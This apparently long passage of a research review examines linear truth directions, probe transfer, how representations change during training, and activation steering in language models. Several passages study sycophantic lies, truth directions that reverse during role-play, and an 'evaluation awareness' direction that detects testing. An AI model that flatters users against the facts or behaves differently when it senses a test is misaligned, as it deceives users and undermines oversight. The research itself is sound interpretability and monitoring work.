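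The same progression occurs across the layers of a single model. In LLaMA-2-13B, the truth directions for city statements and their negations are opposed in early layers, then become perpendicular, and finally align. A study that examines one layer per model could therefore find a difference between two model sizes only because the directions align at different depths.

In the first version of their paper, Marks and Tegmark also considered two other explanations for directions that fail to align. Models might have no truth direction, only features that happen to correlate with truth, or they might have separate truth directions for different kinds of statements, such as negations and comparisons. They rejected the first explanation because it would require a single feature other than truth to correlate with truth in every dataset and also influence the model's verdicts. But their statements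 are all uncontroversial, so the experiments can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

### Affirmative and negated statements in eight models

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes trained on affirmative statements transfer to negated versions of the same facts. The study used eight Llama models and trained probes for each of six topics, including animals, inventors and chemical symbols. It counted transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5.

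| Model | Topics with successful transfer, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its Chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its Chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

They conclude that only capable models have consistent truth directions. To check that the probes weren't constructing these directions themselves, they randomized the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, then trained and tested probes on statements about animals. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58 for four types of probe, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. Pretraining must therefore have created the information the probes read. But this control covers one model and uses the same topic for training and testing, so it doesn't test consistency between contexts or the effect of size.

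The criterion for success is lenient, since an AUROC of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99. If the directions for affirmative and negated statements were unrelated, the AUROC would still be above 0.5 about half the time, and at least four of six independent topics would pass 34% of the time. Llama-2-7B's failure on all six topics is more informative, because it would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. It suggests that this model's directions were often reversed, as one would expect if the probes had found association instead of truth.

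The comparison also mixes size with model generation and training data. Llama-3.1-8B is only slightly larger than Llama-2-7B, but it passed on four topics instead of none. Growing from 7 to 13 billion parameters within Llama 2 made as much difference. Within Llama 3.1, growing from 8 to 70 billion parameters added one topic for the base models and two for the Instruct versions. Bao and colleagues ordered the models by general capability, which fits their results better than parameter count does.

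They also read only one layer of each model, where the difference between true and false statements was greatest relative to the spread within each group. For Llama-2-7B, this ratio had a clear peak only for the Spanish translations, so the choice of layer depended mostly on one topic. The chosen layers were all about 33 to 41% of the way up the model, much lower than the best layers for truth in Qwen2.5.

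### Layers, harder tasks and instructions

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of two Gemma 2 models (2.1 and 8.9 billion parameters) and two Llama 3 models (3.2 and 7.8 billion), all post-trained. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, and it transferred well only from the middle layers.

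They also measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along a general truth direction and how much lay along a direction that reverses when a statement contains "not". The shares were about 0.10 and 0.38 at layer 7, and about 0.33 each at layer 12. If the two directions are perpendicular, ν was about 3.8 at layer 7 and 1 at layer 12, so the cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements was about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 of the base version of this model, so they may have measured the representations halfway through this change. Transfer might have succeeded on more topics a few layers later.

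In all four models, probes transferred well between simple city statements, their negations, and pairs of statements joined by "and". Even a model with two billion parameters can therefore have a truth direction that works across negation, so Llama-2-7B's failure doesn't show that such a direction requires more than seven billion parameters.

Results were worse on harder tasks. In one, the model processed statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on this task reached an AUROC of 0.82 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while a probe trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on the same task. The hidden states therefore contained information about the harder task that the probe trained on the easier one missed. Transfer from simple statements to counting tasks was low in all four models, so Poulis and colleagues found no sign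 that larger models did better. However, their largest model has nine billion parameters, and a model that counts more reliably might also have a more general truth direction.

The truth direction also depended on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement and "Answer:" after it, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the statement alone. Leaving out "Answer" removed most of this effect, so the direction may depend on whether the model is about to give a verdict. Differently worded instructions produced closely aligned directions. Instructions also improved some kinds of transfer. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple city statements when the prompt had no instructions, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when it did. Comparisons between model sizes therefore need the same prompt for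 each model.

Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truths, then tested them on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. Making the model almost nine times larger had little effect on this difficult kind of transfer. In base models, the AUROC was 0.74 at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the post-trained versions, it was 0.59 at 8 billion and 0.62 at 70 billion. Size also made little difference to how well Gurnee and Tegmark's location probes transferred to new countries.

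### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A truth direction can also change its meaning while a conversation is going on. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested Gemma 3 models at different points in prepared conversations. They trained a probe to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then calculated

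margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the correct and incorrect answers. The sum runs over all questions. A negative margin means that the direction now tends to give incorrect answers the higher scores.

The probe might have learned only which answer the model was about to give. To prevent this, Lampinen and colleagues added training examples in which the user had declared an "opposite day" and the model was supposed to answer everything wrong. The resulting probe still reversed in two conversations with the 27B model, one about whether the model was conscious and another in which the model's lines praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described the model as a god. The margin stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation.

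In a scripted argument about consciousness, the margin changed sign repeatedly as the model switched sides. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even when they contained similar claims. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the reversals depend on the role the model is playing.

Larger models were less stable here. The 12B model showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4B model showed little reliable change. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't tell whether size itself caused this difference or whether the smallest model was worse at processing a long conversation.

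The 27B model's answers changed along with its hidden states. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% without the conversation to 0% after it. The direction may consistently represent which answer is correct for the current role. If so, a different label might make the representation look consistent, as labeling pieces "mine" instead of "black" does in Othello. But that direction wouldn't help a developer detect false statements, which requires a direction that tracks facts about the world.

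### One direction or several

A concept can fail a transfer test and still be linear. Under Lee and colleagues' formal definition, a linear representation can use a matrix with several rows, each of which can read a different direction. A concept spread over several directions contradicts only the stronger claim that a single direction is enough.

A probe with one direction can sometimes detect a concept whose direction differs between contexts. Suppose k contexts have perpendicular truth directions of equal length, and hidden states scatter equally in every direction. A pooled probe, which points along the sum of the k directions, keeps 1/√k of the separation between true and false in each context. If each context's own probe has an AUROC of 0.999, the pooled probe reaches 0.99 with two contexts, 0.92 with five and 0.84 with ten.

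A high pooled score on a few contexts is therefore weak evidence of a shared direction, and the pooled probe may be useless in contexts it wasn't trained on. Reversed directions are a more serious problem, because if two contexts have exactly opposite truth directions, the directions cancel when added, and no single weighted sum can read truth correctly in both. A probe would then have to account for the context, so the concept would not be linear across both contexts.

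Ying and colleagues found evidence that general and specific truth directions coexist. They trained a probe on all the kinds of truth they studied, removed its direction from the hidden states, and repeated the process. Each of the first five directions distinguished true from false for every kind. After they removed the general directions, probes trained on a single kind of truth still worked well on that kind but were close to chance on the others. A probe trained on one kind probably combines general and specific directions, which would explain why it transfers well to some kinds and badly to others.

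Ying and colleagues found that steering the model along more specific directions raised its confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the most general direction made performance slightly worse.

There is some evidence that probes trained on several datasets find more shared structure in newer and larger models. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested how well probes for correct answers transfer to other sets of questions. Training the probes on several datasets instead of one improved transfer by 23 to 42 percentage points in three post-trained models with about three to seven billion parameters. In GPT-2 base models, the gain was at most 5.2 points. The GPT-2 models are smaller, but they are also older and had no post-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

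The number of directions for a concept may also increase with model size. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that larger Qwen2.5 models appeared to support more linearly independent directions for refusal. These directions can coexist with a stronger shared direction, because a wider model has room for both. But if other concepts follow the same pattern, a monitor for a larger model may need training examples from more contexts, even if it needs fewer from each.

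## Following a single model through pretraining and post-training

Models of different sizes differ in width, usually in depth, and often in training data. Two checkpoints from the same run share an architecture, a tokenizer and a source of training data, so any difference between their representations comes from the training between them. Comparing checkpoints therefore gives the most direct evidence on whether longer training makes representations more linear.

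Comparing checkpoints leaves other factors uncontrolled. Developers usually train a large model only once, so nobody knows how much the results would change with a different random start. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, rises at the start of a run and falls later, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run differs from the model that a shorter, completed run would have produced. Many developers also end pretraining with extra stages on different text, so a late change may come from that text rather than the additional steps.

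### Truth in OLMo-3

OLMo-3 suits this kind of study because the Allen Institute for AI has published checkpoints from every stage of its training. Training starts with a long first stage, moves to mid-training, usually on more carefully selected text, and then continues on long documents. Wu and Wei trained last-token probes for truth on checkpoints of the 7B and 32B models, using a million labels each time.

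| Point in pretraining | Probe error, 7B | Probe error, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in stage 1 (10,000 steps for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of stage 1 | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of stage 2 | 0.105 | not measured |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

For the 7B model, stage 1 lasts about 1.4 million steps, so the earliest checkpoint comes less than 1% of the way through. Truth is already somewhat readable at this point, because the error is below the 0.5 expected by chance. From there to the released base model, the error falls by about 60% at both sizes. The larger model therefore keeps a similar proportional advantage, with an error 32% lower than the smaller model's at the end of stage 1 and 35% lower in the released version.

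After mid-training (stage 2), the 7B model has almost the same error as the 32B model had at the end of stage 1. Mid-training thus reduced the error about as much as making the model more than four times larger. But this stage changed both the text and the learning rate, and these results can't separate their effects. The 7B model's error then rose slightly, from 0.105 to 0.111, before the final release, so more training doesn't always make truth easier to read.

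The model also learned many facts during these stages, which by itself would lower the probe error. To find out whether its representation of facts also became more linear, one would have to test at each checkpoint whether the model knows the facts, or whether a nonlinear probe outperforms a linear one early in training but not later. Ravfogel and colleagues' small models first memorised facts and only later formed a linear direction for truth. The falling error in OLMo-3 is consistent with that sequence but doesn't confirm it.

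### After accuracy levels off

For easier concepts, probe accuracy levels off too early to track changes over most of training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained linear probes on 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, taken every 1,000 steps. The probes were trained to distinguish morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". Accuracy, averaged over the model's 16 layers, rose from 59% at step 0 to 94% at step 4,000, and was still only 95% at step 36,000. By step 4,000, the model had processed about eight billion tokens, less than half a percent of its full training.

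Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the hidden states and recorded the lowest noise level at which the probe's accuracy dropped below 60%. A representation with a low critical noise is fragile. For a linear probe, we can work out what this measures. Noise of strength σ changes the probe's score from s to

s + σ‖w‖z

where ‖w‖ is the length of the probe's weight vector and z is a random number from a standard bell curve. Suppose that every example lies at a distance d on the correct side of the probe's boundary. Accuracy with noise is then Φ(d/σ), which falls to 0.6 when σ is about 3.9d. Critical noise is therefore roughly proportional to the distance between the examples and the boundary, and this distance can keep changing after every example is on the correct side.

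In OLMo-2 1B, average critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, while accuracy stayed the same. This decline came mostly from shrinking hidden states rather than from the representation becoming more fragile. Halving the length of every hidden state halves d, and therefore the critical noise, even though a retrained probe would classify every example as before. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the hidden states to a standard size, critical noise rose only slightly, from 13.8 to 15.0.

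The same correction removed most of an apparent difference between layers. Late layers tolerated up to 15 times as much noise as early ones before rescaling, but only about twice as much after it. A comparison of model sizes would also need this correction, because the typical length of a hidden state can differ between models.

Models with similar probe accuracy can still differ in rescaled critical noise. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the checkpoint from step 1,000 on three collections of text: fables and fairy tales, repetitive moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and writings by Darwin. Peak probe accuracy was 74 or 75% in all three cases. The critical noise was 1.75 after the fables, 1.87 after Darwin and 1.37 after the moral statements. The 95% interval for the difference between the fables and the moral statements runs from 0.01 to 0.91, so the result is only weak evidence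 that repetitive text leaves examples closer to the boundary.

### When a direction starts to transfer

A transfer test on the same checkpoints showed a change slightly after the rise in accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 pairs of sentences in which the action stays the same but its moral character changes. In one construction the motive differs, as in lying to one's parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a younger brother. The others vary the recipient, the consequence or a person's role. The probe learned from three constructions and had to classify sentences from the fourth.

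| Training step | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 0.67 |
| 5,000 | 0.78 |
| 9,000 | about 0.82 |
| 36,000 | 0.83 |
| Finished model | 0.85 |

A classifier given only the words scored 0.60 on this transfer test, because the constructions share almost none of the words that decide the label. The hidden states must therefore contain something more general than which of those words appear. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model infers the moral character of an action from its context. A simpler explanation is that the model has one direction for unpleasantness, and "humiliate" and "hurt" are both unpleasant words. The word classifier's score doesn't rule this out, because that classifier can't use similarities between different words. Either way, a single direction works across sentences of different kinds, and it forms within about the first 20 billion tokens.

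The direction also remained consistent. In the finished model, transfer accuracy was almost the same as the 0.86 accuracy of a probe trained and tested on all four constructions. Under Yang and colleagues' theory, consistency can peak early and then decline. This model showed no sign of that, but it could still happen for other concepts, especially ones whose meaning depends more on the topic.

The step at which a probe first succeeds is not a reliable measure of when the model acquires the concept. In Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of four datasets, average probe accuracy first reached 70% at step 1,000 for morally loaded words, 2,000 for positive and negative adjectives, 5,000 for the moral constructions and 6,000 for grammatical errors. A classifier given only the words scored 0.86, 0.80, 0.63 and 0.59 on the same datasets, in that order. Probes therefore reached 70% earlier on datasets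 where individual words better predicted the label, so the order may reflect the datasets as much as the model.

### Features that appear, persist and merge

Probes can follow only concepts that a researcher has chosen in advance. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to look for features without choosing them first. A crosscoder reads the hidden states that several checkpoints produce for the same token, and describes all of them with one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If x_c is the hidden state at checkpoint c, the crosscoder computes

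f = ReLU(Σ_c W_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = V_c f + b_c

where f lists the strengths of the features and x̂_c is the reconstructed hidden state. Training chooses the matrices W_c and V_c so that the reconstructions are accurate and f contains mostly zeros. Each column of V_c is the direction of one feature at checkpoint c. If training had instead produced a separate list of features for each checkpoint, researchers would have no direct way to match them.

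Bayazit and colleagues studied how 1B models from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. For each feature, they estimated how much its removal would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form. They then expressed this effect at each checkpoint as a share of the total,

share_c = |effect_c| / Σ_k |effect_k|

A feature with shares of 0, 0.01 and 0.99 matters almost exclusively at the last of three checkpoints.

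Pythia's accuracy on agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and four billion tokens. Early in training, many of the important features detected particular pieces of words, such as "-ans" or "-ists". By four billion tokens, some features detected broader groups, such as plural nouns for people. Accuracy changed little between four and 286 billion tokens, but the representation kept changing, as it did with the moral sentences. New features continued to appear, including one for prepositions and one for nouns formed from verbs.

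BLOOM, which was trained on text in many languages, provides evidence that direction consistency between languages can rise without a comparable rise in accuracy, and doesn't have to rise steadily. After six billion tokens, some features already worked in several languages, but one detected main verbs only in English. By 341 billion tokens, more of the ten most important features for number agreement were the same across languages, particularly English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Accuracy had already been similar at 55 billion tokens, even though the overlap between these four languages was then slightly lower than at six billion.

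Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the other languages, and most features Hindi shared with them detected punctuation or brackets. Hindi verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject, so a shared direction may be less useful in Hindi. Bayazit and colleagues examined only the middle layer, and the languages may share more features in other layers.

Crosscoders can't show whether representations become more linear, because by design they describe every hidden state as a sum of directions. A concept with a nonlinear representation would appear as several features or as part of the reconstruction error. A shared feature can also have a different direction at each checkpoint, since each checkpoint has its own matrix V_c. If a feature persists, the model has kept a similar distinction, but checking whether a probe trained on an earlier checkpoint would still work requires comparing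 the feature's directions.

### Why the number of dimensions isn't a measure of linearity

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many dimensions a model's hidden states occupy. They collected the last-layer states of many texts and found the perpendicular axes along which the states vary most. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along axis i, the effective rank is

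R = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

R equals k when the variance is spread equally over k axes, and it is close to 1 when almost all of the variance lies along one axis, however wide the model is.

Li and colleagues found that the effective rank went through three phases during pretraining, in OLMo-2 and in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. It fell sharply at the start, while the learning rate was rising and the model produced repetitive text. It then grew by a factor of two to three as the model's predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in its training data. Later it fell again, while the model became better at answering factual questions. In OLMo-2 7B, the rank appeared to start another cycle late in training.

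The same sequence appeared in a small linear model trained to classify inputs. The model separated frequent classes early and rare ones later, along directions already in use. The final compression disappeared when all classes were equally common or when the model had enough dimensions for every class. Language models meet both conditions for compression because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the model's width.

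Compression, as measured by effective rank, can't be used to infer that concepts are settling onto fewer, cleaner directions. The squares and circles from the solvable models show why. Let s be the shape, c the colour and t a third independent property, such as size, each equal to +1 or −1, with all combinations equally common.

| Hidden state | Effective rank | Cosine between the shape directions for red and blue things |
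|---|---|---|
| (s, c) | 2 | 1 |
| (10s, c) | 1.06 | 1 |
| (s, c, t) | 3 | 1 |
| (s, c, s·c) | 3 | 0 |

The last two representations have the same effective rank, but shape has one consistent direction in the first and two perpendicular directions in the other. Stretching the shape axis, as in the second row, almost halves the effective rank but doesn't change what a linear probe can read, because the probe can use a smaller weight. Effective rank depends on how much each kind of variation contributes, while linearity concerns how the model represents one concept.

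Li and colleagues also found that removing the 50 highest-variance axes from OLMo-2 7B left its accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, at 97%. Keeping only those 50 axes reduced accuracy to 31%. Much of the information the model uses therefore lies along axes that contribute little to the total variance, and a concept could become more or less linear along them with hardly any effect on the effective rank.

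### What a probe can read and what the model can report

Training can also change whether a model uses information that a linear probe could already read. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) studied this in OLMo-3 32B. They gave the model nine short numbered sentences and added the same vector to the hidden state of every word in one of them, leaving the text unchanged. They then asked the model which sentence had been altered. On the same trials, they used a linear probe to try to identify the sentence from the hidden state just before the model answered.

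When they added a vector four times as long as a typical hidden state at the earliest layer, the results were as follows:

| Point in training | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

At the early checkpoint, a probe could locate the disturbance almost perfectly, but the model's answers were no better than chance (11.1% with nine sentences to choose from). Nearly all the improvement over the rest of pretraining was in the answers, so a study that used only a probe would have found almost no change.

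The comparison depends on the layer and strength at which Rubin and colleagues added the vector, which they chose after examining many combinations. When they added it at layer 6 instead, the released model answered only 37.7% of the questions correctly. The high score also doesn't prove that the model based its answers on the same information as the probe.

The probe reached 37.2% accuracy even before training, when the network's weights were random, compared with 11.3% when the labels were shuffled. Rubin and colleagues then created three untrained networks and removed the instructions and the question. They added a random vector to one of the nine sentences and trained a probe to identify that sentence from a later, unaltered token. With a vector eight times the typical length, the probe identified the sentence 31.5% of the time immediately after the list and 21.5% after another 256 tokens.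 Without the vector, accuracy was about 11% at both positions.

Attention in an untrained network therefore passes on enough of the disturbance for a linear probe to detect its location, so part of the probe's success in the trained model doesn't depend on training. Bao and colleagues' probes for truth, by contrast, did little better than chance on a model with random weights. This difference makes sense because the location of a large disturbance is a property of the input to later layers, while the truth of a sentence depends on facts the network has to learn. An untrained baseline is most informative for concepts that are properties of a layer's input. For these concepts, a high probe score after a few billion tokens is weak evidence that training has created a linear representation.

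### From base model to assistant

Post-training usually makes truth easier for a linear probe to read, and most of the change comes during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers. With a million labels, Wu and Wei found that probe error fell from 0.111 in the OLMo-3 7B base model to 0.096 after post-training, and from 0.072 to 0.062 at 32B. At each size, the probe errors after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning and at the end of post-training were within 0.002 of each other.

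The improvement was larger for probes with few labels. With 1,000 labels, the error was 0.21 for the 7B base model and 0.14 to 0.16 for its post-trained versions. For the 32B model, it was 0.15 before post-training and 0.10 to 0.11 after. Preference tuning reduced the error further at 7B but not at 32B. In Qwen2.5, the post-trained model also had a lower error than the base model at all seven sizes. According to the fitted label laws, a last-token probe on a one-billion-parameter model would need about 280 labels to get halfway from chance to its lowest error before post-training, and 16 after. Post-training thus seems to make the difference between true and false statements much more prominent in the hidden states.

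Some of this may come from the prompt format. Wu and Wei presented each statement as a user's message, and post-trained models have been trained on far more such messages than base models have. A post-trained model may also begin to assess a statement as soon as a user makes it. Post-training didn't help in every family. The post-trained Qwen3.5-27B had an error of 0.036, slightly above the 0.032 that the trend for Qwen3.5 base models predicts at this size.

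Larger models remained easier to read after post-training. With 100,000 labels per model, the exponent of the size law was 0.30 for the post-trained Qwen2.5 models and 0.27 for the base models.

We can't tell from a lower probe error whether the direction itself has moved. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared directions for one concept, whether the model is being tested, across the stages of OLMo-3's training. They took 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). Each pair contains two versions of the same task, one that presents the other party as a real user and one that presents it as an evaluator. The direction is the average difference between the hidden states for the two versions. They then used it to separate real users' messages from questions in an honesty benchmark.

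The direction could already separate the two kinds of text in the base models, and its AUROC increased after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. The cosines show a similar break:

| Versions compared | Cosine, 7B | Cosine, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and any post-trained version | about 0.72 | about 0.83 |
| Any two post-trained versions | at least 0.998 | at least 0.998 |

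A cosine of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees, 0.83 to about 34 degrees, and 0.998 to less than 4 degrees. Supervised fine-tuning therefore turned the direction considerably, while preference tuning and the training of the final reasoning model left it almost unchanged. The turn was smaller in the larger model, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The prompt could again account for part of the change in direction. Heidari and colleagues read the representation at the last token after applying each model's chat format, which has a meaning for a post-trained model that it may not have for a base model. Poulis and colleagues found that, even within a single model, instructions around a statement can make its truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. Using plain text at every training stage would show how much of the change remains without the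 chat format.

A probe trained on the fine-tuned model would probably work on later versions, but a developer would be wise to retrain one that was trained on the base model. Even this is uncertain, because the ordinary cosine is only a rough guide to how well a probe transfers. The near-perfect agreement after fine-tuning is another reason not to equate dimensions with directions. Li and colleagues found that in a different model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning and fell during reinforcement learning. If OLMo-3 follows the same pattern, its direction for being tested barely changed while the spread of its hidden states grew and then shrank.

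Even a stable direction can have different effects on behaviour at different stages of training. Heidari and colleagues added the direction to the hidden states and used another model to score, from 0 to 3, how strongly the output showed awareness of being tested. In the 7B model, the largest effect grew with each stage. In the 32B model, it was greatest in the base version, fell after supervised fine-tuning and rose again in the final reasoning version. Only the 7B model matches the paper's abstract, which describes growth at every stage. The direction hardly moved between the fine-tuned and final versions of the 32B model, so the change in its effect must come from how the rest of the network responds to it.

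## Steering experiments in models of different sizes

A probe tests whether a model's hidden states contain a concept, while steering tests whether the later layers respond to the concept's direction. Probes detect most concepts more accurately in larger models, but steering could become either easier or harder.

### Building a steering vector and setting its strength

Most of these studies build the vector from pairs of inputs that differ in one behaviour. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, used pairs in which the same harmful question, such as a request for help with stealing money, comes with either a refusal or a helpful answer. If h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ are the hidden states for the two versions of pair i at some layer, the steering vector is

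v = (1/N) Σᵢ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

and the experimenter replaces each hidden state h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

The same α can be a strong push in one model and a weak push in another, because the typical length of a hidden state differs between layers and models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports the relative strength

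η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

where r is the average length of the hidden states at that layer. Suppose that v has length 5 in two models whose hidden states have lengths of 50 and 100. With α = 1, η is 0.10 in the first model and 0.05 in the second. If v is perpendicular to the hidden state, it turns the state by 5.7 degrees in the first model and 2.9 in the second. The angle matters because later layers rescale each hidden state before they use it.

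Matching η still doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) studied 50 behaviours and found that the expression of a trait first rises with steering strength and then falls. The same strength may be too weak for one model and too strong for another, so a fair test has to find the best strength for each. Raj does this while limiting how much accuracy the model may lose on three general benchmarks. In four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, 37.5% of the settings chosen under a limit of one percentage point both changed the behaviour and kept the loss within the limit on new data. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did.

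### Predicting which concepts will steer

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, looked for a measurement that could predict whether steering would work. Trained probes failed at this. In Gemma-2-2B, a logistic regression probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer for all five kinds of task in the main experiments. On one of these tasks, continuing sequences such as the months of the year, steering at the probe's best layer raised the probability of the target word by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. A probe with 2,304 weights can separate almost any two groups, even along a direction that the model doesn't use.

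Billa's score instead uses the output weights that the model applies to its last hidden state to choose the next token. The method, called the logit lens, applies these weights to the hidden states of earlier layers without any training. The linear-accessibility score of a layer is

A = share of prompts for which the correct token ranks first

The peak score is the highest value of A across layers. To test it, Billa wrote prompts for 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood". The steering vector was the average hidden state for the first answer minus the average for the second. Adding it to prompts with the second answer should make the first answer more likely. Across the 24 concepts, the peak score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering in each of five models.

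Part of this correlation comes from concepts with a score near zero, for which steering has almost no effect. Among concepts with a score above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but 0.84 to 0.93 in two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B.

The explanation is simplest near the end of the network. If C is the computation from a late hidden state to the scores for each word, then C is roughly linear, so

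C(h + v) ≈ C(h) + C(v)

Steering works if the target word ranks high in C(v). For the odd/even number direction in Gemma-2-2B, "odd" ranks below 13,000th, and steering has almost no effect, although the concept's score is a moderate 0.27.

A representation can be linear and still get a low score. For questions about geography, the logit lens reached at most 28% accuracy in Gemma-2-2B, while a small trained network reached 100%. Billa treats such gaps as a sign of nonlinear encoding, but a trained linear correction to the logit lens raised accuracy at layer 22 from 26% to 70%, so much of the information was linear but poorly aligned with the output weights.

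### A rising trend in Pythia

Billa repeated the test on 23 of the concepts in five sizes of Pythia, all base models:

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average peak score | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| "Steerable" concepts, out of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average rise in the target word's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Rank correlation between score and effect | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

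The number of steerable concepts rises from five to nine and stops growing at 2.8 billion parameters. This row counts a concept as steerable if its peak score is above 0.1, which is a prediction that steering will work rather than a result from steering the model.

The measured effect of steering is about 3.4 times as large in the largest model as in the smallest, but all of that growth happens between the two smallest models. The 410-million-parameter model has an average effect of 0.038, slightly more than a model 17 times its size. These results are good evidence that more concepts line up with the output weights in larger Pythia models, but they do little to show that the effect of steering keeps growing with model size.

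The score could also rise because larger models know more facts. It counts a prompt only if the correct word ranks first. In Gemma-2-2B, the score was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts that the model answered correctly, and between 0 and 0.17 on the others. A larger Pythia model that answers more prompts correctly would therefore probably score higher, even if it represented each known fact in the same way as a smaller model does.

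### A falling trend in Llama 2

Ali and colleagues found that steering had less effect in larger models. They steered the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters towards or away from refusal, one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the refusing answer changed. They summarise the largest effect in each model as

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. They suspect that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because they do more computation after the layer where it enters.

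The formula gives an effect of 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. Over 90% of the decline therefore occurs as model size nearly doubles from 7 to 13 billion, and the further fivefold increase to 70 billion changes the effect very little. The formula has three constants and is fitted to only three models, so its close fit is not evidence that the decline is exponential or that it would continue in other models.

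### Do the two trends conflict?

| | Pythia | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 0.16 to 6.9 billion | 7 to 70 billion |
| Type of model | base | chat |
| What the vector should change | 23 facts and word meanings | refusal |
| Where steering works best | mostly late layers | about 40% of the way up |
| Length of the vector | as computed | rescaled to the average length of the difference vectors |

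The two ranges of model size hardly overlap, so steering could become easier up to about seven billion parameters and harder after that. The studies also differ in several other ways, each of which could produce opposite trends even if size had the same effect in all of them.

Neither study matched the length of its vectors to that of the hidden states. Ali and colleagues rescaled their vectors, but only relative to other difference vectors. If hidden states in the 70B model are long compared with these difference vectors, the same procedure changes them proportionally less. They list trying a stronger vector as a next experiment, which would test their explanation. If later computation only dilutes the vector, a longer one should restore most of the effect.

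Both studies tried many layers, so an unlucky choice of layer doesn't explain either result. But very different amounts of computation follow the best layers. A vector added 40% of the way up has about 19 layers left to pass through in a 32-layer model and 48 in an 80-layer model. In Billa's tests, steering facts works best near the end, where few layers remain to dilute the vector in a model of any size. Dilution could therefore affect steering for refusal but not for the next word in a sentence.

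Whether steering works at middle layers or only at late ones seems to depend on the concept. In Gemma-2-2B, adding the vector from "London" to "Paris" at the middle layer didn't change the text, but adding it at layer 22 of 26 made the model place Big Ben in Paris. But in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Billa could steer refusal from the middle layer onwards.

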